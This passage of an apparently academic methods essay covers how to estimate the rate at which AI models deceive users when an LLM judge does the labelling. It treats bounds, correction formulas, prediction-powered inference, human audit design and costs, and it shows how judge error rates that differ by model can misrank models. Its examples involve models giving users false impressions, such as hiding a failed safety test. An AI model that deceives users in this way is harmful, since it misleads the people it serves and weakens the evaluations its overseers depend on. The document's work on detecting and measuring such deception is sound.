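Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that when judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, the labels alone give no information about the truth. The labels could be completely unrelated to it, so any base rate from 0% to 100% fits them. Adding more judges doesn't change this. Neither does assuming that judges flag violations at least as often as acceptable actions, because that still allows judges who flag both equally often and so can't tell them apart.

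The range narrows if the evaluator has evidence that a judge's accuracy is above some minimum. Let f be the share of actions that the judge flags, a the minimum sensitivity and b the minimum specificity. The base rate then lies between

(f + b − 1) / b and f / a.

We get the upper bound by assuming that the judge catches as few violations as the minimum sensitivity allows and raises no false alarms. We get the lower bound by assuming that it catches every violation and raises as many false alarms as the minimum specificity allows. In the example, each judge flags 20 of 100 actions. If we know that sensitivity is at least 60% and specificity is at least 95%, the base rate is between 16% and 33%, a range that includes the true 30%.

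Chen and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 texts, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. They used GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, all now very old models. The bounds were 49.7% to 70.7% with the models' measured error rates, and 46.8% to 74.4% after allowing for uncertainty in those rates. The bounds remain valid even when models miss the same texts, as all three did with 14.2% of the toxic ones, but a range of more than 20 points is less satisfying than a single estimate.

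The two weaker models did not narrow the bounds, since GPT-4's labels alone gave the same range. But the range widened to between 34.8% and 73.1% when Chen and colleagues ignored which model had given each label and kept only the number of models that flagged each text.

Bounds can also prevent an evaluator from ranking models on weak evidence. In the previous section's example, a judge gave Model A a violation rate of 22% and Model B a rate of 16%, although both broke the policy in 20% of cases. With the same minimums of 60% and 95%, the bounds are 18% to 37% for Model A and 12% to 27% for Model B. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't say which model is safer.

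These bounds are reliable only if the minimums are correct. If the evaluator had measured the judge's 90% sensitivity on Model A's outputs and assumed it also applied to Model B, the upper bound for Model B would be 18%, below the true rate. Nothing in the unlabelled outputs would reveal the mistake. The evaluator therefore needs a calibration sample of each tested model's outputs, with trusted labels.

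### What the inferred class represents

A latent class model divides actions into two groups that account for the pattern of labels, and the researcher decides what to call them. Calling one group "unethical" assumes that the labellers were responding to ethical wrongness.

Suppose they respond to hostile language instead. Of 100 actions, 25 involve hostile language and 30 are wrong:

| | Wrong | Acceptable | Total |
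|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile language | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Polite language | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

In a hypothetical case, every labeller flags 90% of hostile actions and 5% of polite ones, and their errors are independent given the tone. A latent class model would find a base rate of 25%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would fit very well, however many labellers we added, because its assumptions hold exactly. But the class it finds is hostility, and when measured against wrongness, each labeller's sensitivity is only 47.5% and their specificity is 83%.

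A good fit shows that one hidden division could explain why the labels agree, but not that this division is the one we care about, which is again the difference between reliability and validity. Real judges seem to respond to features like tone and length. When Zhao and colleagues analysed judges' scores of scientific peer reviews, the main factor after quality correlated at 0.49 with review length.

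Moral disagreement creates another problem, because the model counts every label that differs from the inferred one as an error. Suppose seven annotators agree that 20 of 100 actions are violations and 70 are acceptable. The other 10 are kind lies, which two annotators consider wrong and five consider acceptable. The best-fitting model puts the kind lies in the acceptable class and gives the two annotators a specificity of 0.875 each.

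The person who correctly caught the 10 violations that every judge had missed has the same figure. We can't tell from the labels alone whether an annotator is careless, holds a minority moral view or is the only one who noticed the harm.

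## What study would support a stronger claim?

To support a stronger claim about a judge, an evaluator needs trusted labels to check the judge's labels against. Suppose a judge labels outputs from four models for deception. Two are Models A and B from the earlier examples, which each break the policy in 20% of cases. The judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs from either model, but it catches 90% of A's violations and only 60% of B's. The evaluator knows none of these rates in advance. Each model answers the same 2,000 prompts, and the judge labels all 8,000 outputs.

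Published checks on deception judges are usually much less thorough than this case requires. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports 86% agreement with human labels and a kappa of 0.72 as evidence for its judge, GPT-4o. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a figure like this guarantees little. Two models that each deceive in 20% of cases would have measured deception rates of 34% and 6% if the 14% of disagreements were all false alarms for the first model and all misses for the second.

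In *LH-Deception* (2025), an expert reviewed 16 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with one. That result is compatible with a disagreement rate anywhere from 0.2% to 30%.

### Deciding what counts as deception

The evaluator first has to write down what the label means. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as deceptive when it systematically misleads to serve an objective other than giving the user accurate information. Its rubric excludes ordinary errors, harmful conduct that misleads nobody, and deceptive plans that the model considered and rejected. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, gives its judge a separate label for hallucinations and failures of ability. Without a rule separating deception from error, an annotator who counts every false statement as deception will disagree with the judge about honest mistakes,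 although neither has misapplied any instruction.

The one disagreement in *LH-Deception* was of this kind. A model cited a source for a performance measure and then proposed a threshold that wasn't in the source. The judge labelled this falsification, while the expert thought the model was free to propose a threshold.

The definition also affects which tested model looks worse. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared several measures of deception with people's ratings of dialogues. The measure that best matched the ratings was how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth. A count of false statements would miss Model B's statements that are technically true but misleading.

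For this study, a response is deceptive if it gives the user a false impression about something that matters to them and the tested model had the correct information. Technically true statements can therefore count, but honest mistakes don't. The judge and the annotators should see the same rule and material. If only the judge can read the tested model's reasoning, for example, the study will partly measure access to evidence.

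### Choosing which outputs people label

Many evaluators have experts label a convenient sample, report an LLM judge's agreement with them, and then rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the human labels once they have justified using the judge. Kim would keep them as the main data and use the judge's labels as supporting information. That requires a random sample in which the evaluator knows each output's chance of selection.

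Suppose people label 400 of Model B's 2,000 outputs. The judge flagged 320 of the 2,000, and the evaluator selects half of those and one in seven of the other 1,680. The sample will contain about 120 violations that the judge caught and 23 that it missed, so sensitivity would appear to be 84%. But each flagged output in the sample stands for two outputs, and each unflagged one stands for seven. Weighting them this way gives about 240 caught and 160 missed, and the correct sensitivity of 60%.

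Selecting extra flagged outputs adds violations to the sample, but none that the judge missed. A second judge from another model family can help find those. Suppose it catches half of the 160 violations that the first judge missed and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable outputs that the first judge left unflagged. It then flags 156 outputs that the first judge did not, and about half of them are violations. If people label 78 of these, they will find about 40 missed violations, compared with about seven in a random 78 of all the outputs the first judge left unflagged.

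People still have to label some outputs that neither judge flagged, because any violations both judges missed will be among those outputs. This can take many labels when violations are rare. If people find no violations in 300 such outputs, the true share could still be as high as 1%.

The evaluator can also measure the second judge's sensitivity and specificity for each tested model on the same human-labelled outputs, without collecting more labels. If the two judges' scores differ for one family of models, the human labels can help show which judge is wrong.

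*SWE-DeceptionBench* compared three candidate judges against human labels and kept the one that agreed most. That is sensible, but an evaluator who does this should measure the chosen judge's error rates on fresh outputs, because chance probably raised its agreement a little on the outputs used to select it.

### Comparing the judge with people

A claim that the judge labels deception better than people requires several independent human labels for each output and a separate reference. Seven annotators per output would allow pools of one, three, five and seven. The reference could come from two specialists who label each output independently and then discuss any disagreements. The specialists should not belong to the pools, see the judge's label or know which model wrote the output.

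The evaluator can then plot accuracy against pool size, as other researchers have done for word ratings, and make a separate plot for each tested model. Each annotator again catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs, independently of the others.

| Labeller | Accuracy on Model A | Accuracy on Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 90% | 90% |
| Judge | 94% | 88% |
| Majority of three annotators | 95% | 95% |
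| Majority of five annotators | 97% | 97% |

The judge still beats one annotator on average, but it does worse than one annotator on Model B and worse than three on both models. Real annotators would share some mistakes, so their curve would probably flatten sooner.

If the judge and the pool err independently, this comparison would need about 240 outputs from Model B to have an 80% chance of detecting the judge's seven-point disadvantage against three annotators. Detecting its two-point disadvantage against one annotator would take thousands of outputs.

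For the safety scores, the evaluator should also report sensitivity and specificity for each tested model, with intervals. A random sample of 400 outputs per model would contain about 80 violations. The 95% intervals for sensitivity would be roughly 83% to 97% for Model A and 49% to 71% for Model B, which is enough to show that the judge detects a larger share of Model A's violations than of Model B's.

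### Correcting the violation rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a judge's score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. It reverses the observed-rate formula:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity, or 5% here. The denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags violations and acceptable outputs at the same rate.

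An evaluator who pools the two models' violations will measure a sensitivity of 75% and get an index of 0.70 for both models. Measuring sensitivity separately for each model gives an index of 0.85 for Model A and 0.55 for Model B.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 22% | 16% | 6 points |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity | 24.3% | 15.7% | 8.6 points |
| Corrected with separate sensitivities | 20% | 20% | none |

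The pooled correction makes the false gap larger, because it divides the observed difference by 0.70. Only the separate correction removes it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in real data, though on multiple-choice biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (an index of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's), and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which includes the actual difference but is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

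The pooled correction also failed on mathematics questions. It put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in the judge's index included zero. An evaluator therefore can't justify pooling just because they found no significant difference between the judge's error rates for the two models. Kim and colleagues, in their work on correlated errors, also recommend measuring error rates separately for every pairing of judge and tested model.

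### How many labelled violations does the correction need?

The evaluator has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the interval has to reflect that. Write p for the observed rate among n judged outputs, π for the corrected rate, s for the sensitivity measured on m₁ labelled violations, and c for the specificity measured on m₀ labelled acceptable outputs. The standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + π² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1),

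and the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either side of the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable in small samples. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term, so a large automated evaluation can still have a wide interval if people have labelled little.

For an interval of plus or minus 5 points, Model A needs a random sample of about 150 human-labelled outputs, including about 30 violations. Model B needs about 660, including about 130 violations. Model B needs more mainly because the formula divides by 0.55 instead of Model A's 0.85, which magnifies every source of error.

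In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels make the whole interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge's observed rate in that example equals its false-alarm rate, so the corrected estimate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the average interval widths were 18 to 27 points.

The evaluator could also use the human labels alone, without the judge. About 250 random labels from each model would give an interval of plus or minus 5 points, because the standard error would be √[0.2 × 0.8/250]. So for Model B, the correction formula needs more than twice as many human labels as an evaluation with no judge.

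Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can label unlimited outputs, both must be at least 89% when the true rate is 20%, and at least 96% when it is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

### Why error rates don't carry over to another model

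Labelling a new sample for every tested model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) shows why this can fail even if the judge cannot identify the model it is assessing. The judge's accuracy may depend on features of the output, such as its length, and these may differ between the tested models. The paper cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

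The paper gives the exact error in the corrected rate when an evaluator applies borrowed error rates to a new model. If specificity is the same everywhere, the error is

true rate × (the judge's sensitivity on this model − the borrowed sensitivity) / the borrowed index.

The error is 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.75)/0.70, or −4.3 points, for Model B and +4.3 points for Model A. The ranking reverses when the difference between two models' errors exceeds the true difference between them. Even if Model B deceived users in 30% of cases, its rate after the pooled correction would be 23.6%, and it would still rank as safer than Model A.

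Ameur and colleagues tested the shortcut on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. Borrowed error rates never produced the correct ranking in 250 runs, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time.

One possible remedy is to measure error rates separately for each type of output. Another simulation divided outputs into 48 types by length, task and tool use. With 600 labels, only 21% of the target outputs belonged to types with enough labels to measure the judge's accuracy. With 4,800 labels, that share rose to 81%, but the average error was still about 8 points.

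Having people label a random sample of each agent's own outputs worked much better. With a 12% sample, the average error was about 2 points. In the four-agent benchmark, the intervals from such audits contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

The audit starts with a predicted probability of violation for every output, based on the judge's label and features such as length. If people label an output, the estimator adds their label minus the prediction, divided by the output's chance of selection. Suppose an output has a predicted probability of 0.1 and a one-in-seven chance of selection. If people label it and find a violation, it contributes 0.1 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.4 to the average. If they don't label it, it contributes 0.1. Over repeated samples, these contributions average to the true label even when the predictions are poor. Kim proposes the same estimator.

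Their protocol for using such an audit has several steps:

1. Fix the population of tasks and keep the result for each task.
2. Have people label a random pilot sample, with known chances of selection.
3. Use the pilot to check where the judge is informative and where people's labels are hardest to predict.
4. Draw a second random sample, with more labels where the predictions are least certain.
5. Report an interval for each agent and a range of possible ranks, instead of a single ordering.

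The fourth step helps only a little on average. In their simulations, giving every output the same chance of being labelled produced about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation. An evaluator with limited statistical help could therefore skip this step, unless violations are so rare that a uniform sample would contain hardly any.

Evaluators also need to decide in advance when to stop labelling. When an ordinary 95% interval was recalculated after every output, it contained the true value at every check in only 54% of simulations. Ameur and colleagues use a wider type of interval that stays valid however often evaluators check it. They also group tasks that come from the same source, because treating related tasks as independent made tied systems look different in 19% of simulations.

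The main limitation of this evidence is that it is mostly simulated. According to the paper, tests on real agents with live judges are still needed.

### How much human labelling can a judge save?

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's labels with a smaller human sample without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It uses the human sample to measure the difference between the judge's overall rate and the human rate, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate.

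In a random sample of 400 outputs from Model A, the judge would flag about 88 and people would find about 80 violations. The judge's rate is 2 points too high, so the estimate drops from 22% to 20%. In 400 outputs from Model B, the judge would flag 64 and people would again find 80. Here the judge's rate is 4 points too low, so the estimate rises from 16% to 20%. A refined version of this correction gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

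Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula. The correction formula uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It does not use the violation rate in the human sample, which is itself an estimate of the overall violation rate.

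| Human-labelled outputs needed for plus or minus 5 points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 246 | 246 |
| Correction formula | 146 | 663 |
| Prediction-powered inference, refined version | 88 | 165 |

These figures assume random samples and 2,000 judged outputs per model. With 400 human labels per model, the refined version would estimate the difference between Models A and B to within about 4 points, or about 6 points after allowing for all six comparisons among four models.

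The correction formula still works when the human sample has a different base rate from the outputs under test, an advantage that Lee and colleagues emphasise. Suppose an evaluator deliberately chose Model B's human sample so that half the outputs were violations. People would find violations in 50% of the sample, and the judge would flag 32.5%. Simple prediction-powered inference would then add the 17.5-point difference to the observed 16%, giving 33.5%, while the correction formula would still give 20%. Weighting each output by its known chance of selection also solves this problem, which is another reason to record those chances.

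However, no method of this kind can save much human labelling when the judge is no better than the tested model. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited judged outputs, the judge can replace at most a share ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score, ρ² is at most one half, so at least half of the human labels are still needed.

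In a safety evaluation, the tested model's score is its share of safe outputs. The limit applies when the judge mislabels outputs at least as often as the tested model misbehaves, which can easily happen when violations are rare. The table uses a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| True violation rate | Outputs the judge mislabels | Largest possible saving in human labels |
|---|---|---|
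| 20% | 6.0% | 67% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 41% |
| 1% | 5.1% | 13% |

The same judge is quite useful at a 20% violation rate but nearly useless at 1%, because at 1% most of its flags are false alarms. Many safety evaluations have violation rates closer to 1%, and human labelling is hardest to afford for those evaluations.

In experiments on general knowledge questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that judges' yes-or-no labels rarely more than doubled the value of human labels. The exceptions came from strong judges assessing Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helped somewhat. A judge can also replace more human labels when judging is much easier than behaving well, for example if a record shows exactly which facts the tested model concealed.

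### What the study would cost

The expert in *LH-Deception* took three hours to review 16 decisions, or about 11 minutes each. At that pace, two specialists would need a combined 600 hours or so to each label 400 outputs from each of the four models, not counting discussion. Short chatbot answers should be quicker to label, because the 16 decisions were rounds in a long simulated interaction.

Comparing the judge with pools of annotators would cost more. Seven people labelling 240 outputs from each model would produce 6,720 labels and take about 1,260 hours. The evaluator needs these labels to claim that the judge does better than people, but not to estimate how often each model deceives users, so the specialists' labels should come first when money is short.

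An evaluator could save money by running the pool comparison once and repeating only the specialists' audit for each new model. But the comparison would cover only the old models' outputs, and a new model might deceive users in ways that change which labeller is better.

Kim's method helps with planning the audit. Suppose the evaluator wants the precision that 200 human labels would give, and in a pilot the judge's labels explain 70% of the variance in the human ones. People then need to label 100 outputs if the judge labels 400, or 65 if it labels 2,000. They need to label at least 60 however many the judge labels. Dividing outputs into groups and having people label more where the judge is less reliable reduced the total by at most 13% in Kim's examples.

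### When the human reference is wrong

A fair objection to this design is that it treats specialists' labels as the truth, though specialists make mistakes too. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. Ameur and colleagues also treat expert labels as correct.

Suppose the specialists miss one in five of Model B's violations, and the judge misses all of these too. The specialists find a violation rate of 16%, and the judge appears to catch 75% of violations instead of the true 60%. Both the correction formula and prediction-powered inference then give Model B a rate of 16%. Labelling more outputs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. These methods can make a judge's scores agree with the reference on average, but they can't make the scores more accurate than the reference.

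The objection is not a reason to use the judge alone, since its errors would then go unmeasured. It is also not a reason to use cheaper human labels, because Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any biased labeller, including poorly instructed crowd workers.

A better response is to give the specialists evidence that the judge and annotators lack. The evaluator could build some scenarios around a recorded fact. For example, the tested model could be told that a product failed a safety test before a customer asks about it. The specialists could then check the answer against the record instead of relying on how honest it sounds. Such scenarios may be easier to label than natural conversations, so they can expose a weak reference but can't prove that a reference is reliable elsewhere.

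The specialists should also review a random sample of outputs on which the judge and the annotators agree. Reviewing only disagreements would take less work, but it could only raise the judge's measured accuracy. Reviewers might decide that the judge was right in some of those cases, but they would never see the violations that both the judge and the annotators had missed.

Some outputs will remain borderline even with a clear rule and good evidence. If the specialists can't settle 3% of Model B's outputs, the evaluator can calculate the model's violation rate twice, once counting those outputs as deceptive and once counting them as acceptable. If a difference between two models disappears under one of these choices, it is too small to support a ranking.
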